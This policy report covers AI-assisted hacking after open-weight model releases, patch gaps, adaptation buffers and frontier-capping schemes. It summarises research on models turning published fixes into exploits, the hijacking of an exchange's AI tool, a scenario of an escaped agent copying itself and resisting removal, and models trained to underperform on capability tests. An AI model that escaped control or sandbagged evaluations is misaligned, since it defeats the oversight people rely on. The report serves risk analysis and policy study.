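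The PHP Foundation planned to release the fix on 21 October, but the secret got out more than six hours early. Amazon had already seen attacks on 17 October. Dan Lorenc, whose team helped test the fixes, said the team had independently found the same flaw in one night by asking a frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Attackers with access to a similar model could have done the same.

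Some sites shut down while they waited. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, and Something Awful closed its forums. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, was attacked soon after the announcement and briefly went offline. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP and simulated attacks using models that ran on their own machines. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, thought there could have been "no lights, no traffic signals" if many organisations had not done similar work.

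GitLab, a service that stores and manages software code, also had a critical flaw that week. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that some security experts began to call the month "Black October", and that people worried about a "hackpocalypse" in which hackers with AI would take down large parts of the internet.

The name makes the month sound worse than it was, because most of the bad news was about flaws that researchers had found and were helping to fix. But until an organisation installs a fix, attackers can use the announcement to work out where its systems are vulnerable. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 can turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack for about $1,000.

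### The attacks

The clearest official account came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which on 24 November reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the Centre did not consider them novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

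Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all breaches by unauthorised access, whether or not AI was involved.

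On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Of these reports, this one comes closest to the catastrophes people feared, but trying to break into a power company still falls far short of causing a blackout.

### Binance

The largest single loss had little to do with attackers' AI. In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

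The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool was the only new element in the theft and that none of the other steps needed AI. If Segal is right, restricting the models available to attackers would probably not have stopped the theft, but better control over what Binance's tool could do might have.

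The sum is more than six times the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage in California's SB 53, but far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Hackers also stole enormous sums from cryptocurrency exchanges long before AI could help them.

### Which models were responsible?

Open-weight models had little to do with the start of the wave of disclosures. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, reports of flaws on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had already quadrupled between January and March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting them more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Microsoft's July update dealt with 622 flaws (Ullrich, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, 2026), six weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Researchers found the PHP flaws with a closed model.

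The timing of the rise in attacks fits the release of GLM-5.3 better than that of K3.1 Pro. British officials date the rise from September, just after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Japan's 16-day count ended before the first known attacks on PHP and well before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so neither can explain that count. Older open models could have contributed, and GLM-5.3 is an obvious candidate.

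But other things changed in the same weeks. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, and the British warning cites resold access as well as open models. Attackers also had a growing number of published fixes to study. The rise would probably have been smaller without open models, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

Better records might not settle this. The developer of a closed model can search its logs for an attack and identify the account, but someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves no such record. Investigators will therefore tend to find closed models even if attackers prefer open ones. An investigator who finds no account to blame may also make the opposite error and assume that the model was open.

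The figures also reflect the work of defenders. Organisations were fixing flaws throughout the summer, including many of the more than 10,000 that Anthropic's partners had found. Incident counts therefore cover only the harm that happened despite this work, and do not show how much harm the same models would have done if organisations had not prepared.

### Did Mythos Preview deserve the alarm?

If Mythos Preview was never as dangerous as Anthropic thought, the spread of similar models would be a poor test of either view. In its June review, Epoch AI separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw and building an attack that exploits it.

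There is strong evidence that the ability to build attacks jumped with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into an attack that ran whatever code the attacker wanted, but Mythos Preview often could. Some sceptics saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they were looking at an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

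The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase could reflect a much better model, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security company AISLE claimed some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already chosen the code to look at.

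The results also varied between partners. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models were not just hype. Its distinction between finding flaws and turning them into working attacks also helps explain what happened in the autumn. If the ability to find flaws had been spreading since at least the start of the year, GLM-5.3 gave attackers the other thing they needed, a cheap way to exploit flaws. That skill is most useful to someone who can already read about a flaw in a public announcement.

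### "More or less fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, made the most direct case that the April warnings were wrong. In a post shortly before October's wave of disclosures, he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that had caused the alarm, that its weights had been out for more than a month, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Even if Mythos had leaked in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden jump in risk.

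The post drew steady criticism. On 25 October, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand devoted part of a podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), to whether they had been wrong. Five days later, Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he still largely stood by the argument, "but I'm nervous about it". He conceded that he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and that the word understated an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software.

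Some critics objected that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered with the April quotations and argued that what matters is how the public and the federal government hear such warnings. Wiblin's statement supports him, but Anthropic's was more cautious than Lambert's summary suggests.

Mowshowitz gives a different answer in his account of the PHP emergency. He compares it to the Y2K bug, a date error that could also have gone very badly if programmers hadn't corrected it before the year 2000. The comparison is reasonable, but it can be taken too far. No outcome could count against the warning if damage is treated as proof that it was right and the absence of damage as proof that people listened.

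Lambert also points out that a flaw is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox attack built with GLM-5.3, someone has to set up a website and get victims to visit it. He thinks open models help balance attack and defence. The Internet Archive's use of models on its own machines is a small example.

His argument works better for GLM-5.3 than for Mythos in April. As he expected, the infrastructure did not collapse in the three months after GLM-5.3's release. But a leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had found those 10,000 flaws, and while a large part of the web still had the old PHP bug. The leak would have helped defenders too, but attackers can start immediately, while defenders have to find each flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it. Lambert's "acceleration" might have been much harder to manage if it had started five months earlier.

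### A threshold for weak targets

Neither view of danger was enough by itself to predict what happened in the autumn. Attacks rose as GLM-5.3 spread. If danger depended only on a lead over defenders, the spread should have changed little, because the best closed models were ahead of GLM-5.3 the whole time. But the laboratories' lead did not help organisations that were still running last year's software.

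Good security practice was enough to stop nearly all the attacks that British officials saw, which suggests that danger does not depend only on a model's absolute level of ability. Hacking seems to have many thresholds, one for each standard of defence, and open-weight models have now passed the lower ones. An organisation can move to a higher threshold by installing fixes promptly, whereas a city could not protect itself from a 1945 atomic bomb by being better run. For organisations that cannot afford to install fixes promptly, a downloadable model is dangerous whatever happens at the frontier.

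The higher thresholds have not been properly tested, because no open model has yet shown the ability that OpenAI calls Critical, and K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a month by early December. The attacks that officials detect are also likely to be the clumsier ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the danger is greatest at middle levels of capability, so further progress could increase the danger before reducing it. Lambert expects the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

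### Biology and autonomous agents

The autumn's experience is a poor guide to the risk of biological attacks. Hackers attempt thousands of attacks a day, so a change in their tools soon shows up in the statistics. An attack with a pathogen would be rare and take long preparation. Suppose publishing a model created a 20% chance per year of a major biological attack (an invented figure). There would still be about a 95% chance of no such attack in any three months, so a quiet autumn would be very weak evidence that the model was harmless.

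Defenders against a pathogen would also lack the main advantage they had in October, because nobody can send a vaccine over the internet the way programmers sent the PHP fix. A government that learned from Black October that it could release first and repair later would be in serious trouble if it applied that lesson to pathogens.

People using AI as a tool carried out the reported attacks, so breach counts don't show whether an agent operating outside human control could pay for its own servers or hide from the police for months. The two problems share only the supply of badly protected machines, which shrinks as organisations install fixes.

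## Can defenders prepare within the lag?

Open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking by four to seven months. In that time, a big software company with early access to a frontier model can fix many flaws, but many of its customers take too long to install the fixes. Most defences against a pathogen take longer than this lag to build. It is not even clear what a defence against an AI agent outside human control would be.

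### Toner's case for using the time

Toner agrees with advocates of strict control that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. She rejects only their conclusion that governments must therefore keep such models from spreading at all. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang had drawn that conclusion and wanted governments to track advanced chips, lock down model weights and require safeguards against misuse.

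Toner thinks this would work for a couple of years at most, because a given capability keeps getting cheaper. She imagines a bomb needing less and less uranium, until inspectors have to monitor anyone who owns a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Such controls would be invasive and ineffective.

Many supporters of open models end their argument there, but Toner points out that the danger remains. She proposes instead using the lag as an adaptation buffer, since frontier models show what attackers will soon be able to do. Much of the preparation, such as planning how to recover from a major cyberattack or stockpiling protective equipment, needs no AI. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and testers can do so by spotting a capability before it fully arrives, so that preparation starts sooner.

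Toner says that defending with the newest models works in some cases, but only as one part of the preparation. She also acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the changes too hard. If several threats arrive within a few years, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances". She claims only that preparing is a better bet than clamping down on access.

The argument is weakest where no affordable defence exists. In Bostrom's thought experiment, in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, a longer buffer would only postpone the disaster. A government that relies on a buffer also cannot undo that choice once a model's weights are public.

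### Avoiding, defending and remedying

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a way to decide how to prepare. They assume a capability has spread and trace what happens next. Someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. People can intervene before each step, by avoidance, defence or remedy. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff.

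| Step | What happens | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal has a model write personal messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. | Avoidance: the company makes staff names and contact details hard to find. |
| Initial harm | Someone falls for a message, and the criminal gets into secret files. | Defence: the company trains its staff, installs software that warns of suspect emails, and lets only a few people open the files, with a colleague's approval. |
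| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses. | Remedy: the company has left false documents among the real ones. The government gives experts reasons not to work for that state. |

None of these measures requires the company to have better AI than the criminal, and it could probably take most of them within a few months. The same is true of some protections for infrastructure. Backup power keeps a hospital running whichever model an attacker used to take down the grid, and a city that has practised restarting its grid will restore power sooner.

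Societies usually know about a danger long before they act on it. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring the results. For smoking, the last step took decades, even after people widely understood the harm. That step requires agreement about the problem, institutions with enough money and staff, and sometimes cooperation between countries. A lag of a few months leaves little time for this unless the work has already begun.

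### Finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's early-access programme, Project Glasswing, was the first large attempt to use the buffer. Its roughly 50 partners had almost five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

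Finding flaws therefore fits easily within the lag. Fixing them is harder, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results by 22 May:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
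| Fixed | 75 |

Some of the 530 flaws went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Across all severities, maintainers had fixed only 97 of 1,596 flaws, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called it "weird" that almost nothing had been fixed and complained that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic says that most of the reports were recent, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that many have more reports than they can handle. Several had asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, which is quick for one flaw but too slow for a volunteer with dozens. Companies repairing their own code did much better, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available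 model.

Researchers customarily keep a flaw secret for 90 days after reporting it so that the maintainer has time to fix it, and 90 days is most of a five-month lag. Even if everyone followed the custom, a flaw reported after 2 June could still have been unfixed when GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August. On 22 May, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed flaws to report.

### Getting users to install the fix

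A fix protects only those who install it. Suppose Anthropic reported a flaw on 22 May and the maintainer had a fix ready on 5 June. A hospital that installs fixes within two weeks would have it by 19 June, about ten weeks before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. A hospital that updates every three months might not have it until 5 September, a few days after the weights came out.

Schneier notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that much old software, including the software in internet-connected devices, has no security team to update it, and some of it cannot be updated at all. If a device cannot be updated, the only fix may be to replace it.

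Software makers have long kept the details of a flaw private to give users time to update. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. But Firefox is open source, so the fix is public, and a capable model can work out a lot about the flaw from it.

### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

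Mozilla publishes a fix in Firefox's code before it ships the version that contains it, and the interval is called the patch gap. In Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user who visited the attacker's page would have lost a private file without clicking on anything.

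The $1,000 does not include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Attacks on Google Chrome cost about as much and failed. But the team had not yet tried Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be better at this work, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

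Turning a published fix into an attack used to take an expert a good deal of time, so most users could update before many attackers were ready. Now the fix has to reach users within a day or two, but Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly. If Mozilla publishes a fix the day after an update, users get it six days later at the earliest. An attacker who needs two days to develop the attack then has four days in which it works on everyone, including people who install every update immediately.

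Keeping source code secret may not stop AI from turning software fixes into attacks. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. It did the same for eight of 18 Firefox fixes. No one has yet shown that an open model can do this to Windows.

Real attackers are already this fast. In July, Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reported an attack on government customers that exploited a critical flaw nine hours after its disclosure. Digital Today, citing Google's research, describes two other attacks, one 20 hours after disclosure and the other after nine hours and 41 minutes.

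Preparation during the lag can therefore make some people less safe. Each of the thousands of fixes from Project Glasswing protects those who install it, but also gives attackers a clue about how to attack those who haven't. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and ship them sooner. These changes would help people whose software updates itself, but not an organisation that waits for its next quarterly maintenance.

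### A restricted model for defenders

A week after Epoch AI's report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. OpenAI rates it Critical. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that at first only selected members of a programme called Daybreak Red could use it, because of fears that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that the model is trained to stay within the limits researchers set.

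GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux, the operating system that most servers run, and built working attacks for 948 of them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model built attacks for 166 with the same tools. The Linux attacks let someone with limited access to a machine gain more, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). It also found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as serious, and showed that 30 known ones were worse than people had thought.

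Building attacks helps defenders decide what to fix first. OpenAI sent Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber starting sometime between March and June 2027. The developers have until then to review the fixes, and Linux users to install them.

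Defenders outside the programme have less time, because they must wait for access or a fix. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) accepts that restricted access gives big companies a useful head start, but warns that it leaves out the independent maintainers whose code those companies depend on. Ordinary frontier models may not be a substitute. On one test of attacks against widely used server software, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, under a different access scheme, refused them all. Maintainers could use GLM-5.3 instead, but attackers can use it too.

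### Biology takes longer

The lag in biology is less certain than in hacking. By June 2026, open models had probably reached the level that prompted Anthropic's first precautions in May 2025, giving defenders a buffer of about 13 months. Toner had argued that the buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

The simplest defence is to screen orders for DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Although each check is quick, making the checks compulsory is slow. President Biden ordered federal screening rules in October 2023, and they were due to apply to buyers with federal research money 18 months later, from late April 2025. Within two weeks of that date, President Trump told officials to revise or replace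 them.

Detecting an outbreak and making a vaccine are different because much of the work can start only after an attack. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in early December 2019, and the authorities in Wuhan raised the alarm at the end of the month. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. Giving half the world's people a first dose took most of another year. An international coalition that funds vaccine research wants to cut the development time to 100 days, but a contagious disease can spread around the world in that time.

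The lag gives governments time to prepare for unknown pathogens, although no lag is long enough to make a vaccine against one that nobody has seen. Toner suggests drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, and stockpiles of protective equipment. A government could buy masks within a few months, but new drugs and factories usually take years, so it would have to start work on them well before a dangerous model appears.

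### What would a defence against an agent be?

Bernardi and colleagues apply their three steps to a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI. People could limit automation in important jobs, require a human to approve major decisions, and remove a system that does harm. All of this assumes that the system is used by an organisation that can remove it.

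An agent copying itself across other people's machines has no employer. Companies that rent out chips could make it harder for the agent to buy computing power by checking who their customers are. Owners could secure the machines it might break into, and investigators could hunt down the copies. Because the first two measures resemble existing work against fraud and hacking, defenders could use the lag to prepare them.

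Finding and removing the copies could take far longer. The Conficker worm, a simple program that spread between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. It was still on hundreds of thousands of machines more than six years later. An AI agent needs better hardware than a worm, so fewer machines would be able to run it, but it could react when people tried to remove it.

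Defenders may have no buffer if the first agent to escape is a frontier model. Toner writes that people have long experience of criminals with better tools, but none of machines more capable than themselves.

### When is a lag long enough?

| Defence | How long it takes | Does it fit within 4 to 10 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hundreds of serious flaws in a company's software | About a month (Anthropic) | Yes |
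| Fixing one serious flaw | Two weeks on average (Anthropic) | Yes, unless the maintainer has too many |
| Shipping a browser fix | Up to a week between updates (Ament and colleagues) | Yes, but an attacker may need only 12 to 48 hours |
| Replacing devices that cannot take updates | As long as the owner keeps them | Usually not |
| Making DNA screening compulsory for federally funded buyers | 18 months from order to planned start | No |
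| Developing a vaccine | Almost 11 months for COVID-19, after the outbreak | No |
| Removing every copy of a self-spreading program | More than six years for Conficker | No |

A lag is tolerable if the people at risk can finish their defences before the capability spreads, and can then keep up with attackers who have it. The time available to them starts when they learn of the danger or get the means to deal with it. For software, defenders must clear the backlog of old flaws within months, then install each new fix within a day or two. Browser makers may manage this. Axios reported that experts expected that, for another two to three years, attackers would benefit from automation sooner than defenders. That is several times the present lag.

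Society also has to be able to survive harm to whatever remains undefended. A few hundred companies that miss an update will lose money and data. But if those companies run water supplies, or if the missing defence is a vaccine, the harm could be catastrophic even if nearly everyone else prepared in time.

Defenders who cannot pay for early access, hire security staff or interrupt their work to update may get no protection from the lag. Lengthening it from five months to ten does little for a small water company that would not use the extra time. Such a company needs suppliers whose software updates itself, or a government that pays to replace equipment that cannot be patched.

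## Would capping the frontier also cap trailing actors?

A government could cap the frontier to give defenders more time. A cap would probably slow trailing actors, because much of their progress comes from copying the leaders. It would not stop them, because they would still have their researchers, their chips and the models they had already downloaded.

How much a cap helps depends mostly on where governments set it. A cap set below a dangerous level of capability may delay trailing actors from reaching that level by more than a year, while one set above it delays them only slightly.

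### What followers lose and what they keep

While the frontier advances, followers get a stronger model to distil every few months. Under a cap, they could still distil the last frontier model, but they would have less to learn from it as they caught up. They would also stop getting new methods from the leaders, and proof that new ideas work, as o1 provided for reasoning models. A follower would have to find the next such idea itself and pay for the failed attempts.

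The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted frontier development. These figures are judgements, since nobody has seen the frontier halt. The project thinks China's reliance on American work is a reason for the United States to slow its own companies even if China does not join in.

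The AI Futures Project also suggests that slowing down could leave the United States further ahead at the most dangerous capability levels. A foreign state can probably steal any American laboratory's best model today, so if a laboratory races to build a very capable model, China may steal it almost immediately. A slower laboratory has time to improve its security first. Even so, the group thinks that a purely American slowdown could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

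Followers would keep what they had before the halt, including weights as capable as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro and any training data they had collected from closed models. They could probably keep collecting such data. The group's simplest way to enforce a pause is to make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which leaves none for training. The best models would stay on sale, so followers could buy their answers and train on them.

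### Gan's model of a halted leader

Gan's full model adds two things to the simple version described at the start of this report. The follower's compute grows, and better AI makes its research more productive. If *F* is the leader's capability and *B* is the follower's, the follower's progress per month is

*a* × e^(*γt*) × *p*(*B*) + *d* × (*F* − *B*).

The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at a basic speed *a* and grows with research capacity. In the main example, that capacity doubles every year. The factor *p*(*B*) is how productive research is with models at the follower's current capability. The second part is diffusion, which works as in the simple version.

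Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then solves for the values of *a* and *d* that would produce both. With those values, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. These figures are illustrative, not estimates, and the share is sensitive to the assumed lag. In the simple version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

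Followers do most of their catching up early, when there is still a lot to copy. In the simple version, a follower six months behind closes 41% of the gap in the first three months after the halt, and only the last 12% in the final three.

A follower with plenty of chips depends much less on copying. With as much compute as the leader and no diffusion, it catches up in 4.4 months, which is less than its six-month lag because compute has grown since the leader covered the same ground. The follower in the main example is far weaker, with research worth only 1.7% of the leader's compute. A serious rival might have more. Based on Gan's results for other followers, one with a tenth of the leader's compute would probably catch up in eight or nine months.

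The model also gives an estimate of how long a follower would take to go beyond the cap. Suppose a dangerous level lies six months of full-speed progress past the point where the leader halts. If the leader had carried on, a follower six months behind would have reached that level after about a year. With the halt, the follower takes 12 months to draw level with the leader and about 16 more to reach the dangerous level, because it no longer has anyone to copy. The cap therefore provides a valuable delay of about 16 months, but it does not stop the follower from reaching the dangerous level.

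Slowing the frontier has a similar effect. Suppose the frontier in the earlier worked example slows from 20 points a year to 10. In the simple version, the trailing actor eventually slows to 10 as well, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 7.5. If the frontier slows to less than about 4 points a year, the rate the trailing actor can manage by itself, the trailing actor eventually overtakes it.

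### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a cap is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* recommends it through a scenario in which the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

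Plan A deliberately helps trailing actors catch up. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would let several companies in several countries reach comparable levels, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead. Companies would also have to publish their model designs and training methods. In the model's terms, that makes diffusion as fast as possible. The reasoning, as backslashN describes it, is that publishing methods is safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them.

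The danger is that a country could advance in secret, which takes less time the longer both countries keep installing chips. Gan calculates how thorough inspections would have to be to deter a trailing country from trying.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret advance needs to reach the frontier | Average time inspectors could take to find it and still deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
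| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months |

Inspectors can deter cheating even if they are slower than the cheat. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of getting caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which offers little reassurance if success could be catastrophic.

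In the main example, the two countries stop being willing to pay for enough inspections after 18.9 months, well short of the five years Plan A's pause is meant to last. The agreement fails even sooner if the countries are evenly matched, lasting only 12.4 months when a 12-month lead would be decisive. The 18.9- and 12.4-month figures depend on invented payoffs and costs, so they do not predict when a real treaty would fail.

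The calculation may be unfair to Plan A because it lets the cheat use all of its growing compute. Under Plan A, inspectors would be watching most of those chips, so a secret project would have only the ones it had hidden. 80,000 Hours reports that if the deal broke down, each country could also destroy the other's newer chips with built-in kill switches. The danger would then depend on how many chips a country could hide and how much it could do with published methods. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

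Anthropic's low figures for training compute, discussed earlier, made a secret project look easier. In a reply to backslashN, one user concluded that the pause in Plan A could not last as long as hoped. Another user was less worried, arguing that if, for example, Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

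### A cap on compute or a cap on capability

A compute cap limits the number of operations used to train a model, while a capability cap limits what the finished model can do. A trailing laboratory that can afford only a hundredth of the permitted compute stays within a compute cap, however capable its models become. A capability cap would apply to it once one of its models reached the limit, if someone tested the model.

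Compute is easier to check than capability, and a developer might train a model to do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. A limit on pretraining loss is a compromise between limiting compute and limiting capability. It accounts for more efficient methods, which reach the same loss with less compute, but Kaplan notes that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

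A compute cap does not stop even the frontier from advancing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pretraining compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If methods also become six times as efficient each year, a leader's effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) grows 24- to 30-fold a year. Under a compute cap, it would still grow sixfold. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so the frontier would advance at a little over half its uncapped speed.

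Total compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. Training o1 to reason probably took less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI spent pretraining GPT-4o, yet it greatly improved the model's results. Epoch AI warns that a future model could stay far below a compute threshold and still be more capable than the models the threshold was meant to catch.

Suppose governments cap training at 10^27 operations and a trailing actor can afford 10^25. The actor can match a model trained at the cap with today's methods once methods are 100 times as efficient. If efficiency rises by a factor of *x* each year, that takes ln 100 / ln *x* years. For *x*, the table uses the low and high ends of the range in Barnett and the central estimate discussed earlier.

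| Actor's compute, as a share of the cap | Efficiency rises 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| A thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

These times assume that the actor learns of every improvement and never buys another chip. If its compute also quadrupled each year, as in Gan's main example, the 2.6 years would fall to 1.4. An actor that missed some improvements would take longer. The leaders would still be ahead, because they could use the same improvements on the full 10^27 operations.

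Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold a year, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to about 10^23 after five years to hold capability constant. OpenAI used about that much compute for GPT-3 in 2020, so by then the rule would apply to universities and small companies. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable eventually if progress continues, for example when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

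### Do better methods need bigger training runs?

The table assumes that efficiency keeps rising at the same rate after the cap. It might rise more slowly for a trailing actor with little compute, because some methods, such as the transformer, help large models far more than small ones.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency gains in very small models. They trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, with up to 10^19 operations. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

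If those two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, an actor with a hundredth of the capped compute would need about seven years, not 2.6, to match today's capped level. But the experiments used a millionth of the 10^25 operations that this actor can use. They also left out training after pretraining, which has improved a great deal, and relied on fairly easy tests.

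An actor with 10^25 operations is fairly large. DeepSeek's R1 took fewer, and 10^25 is the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with limited compute. American export controls restricted the company's access to the best chips, yet the final training run took only 2.8 million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips could finish in about two months. A well-funded laboratory may therefore be able to use a method that needs scale, even if a lone user cannot.

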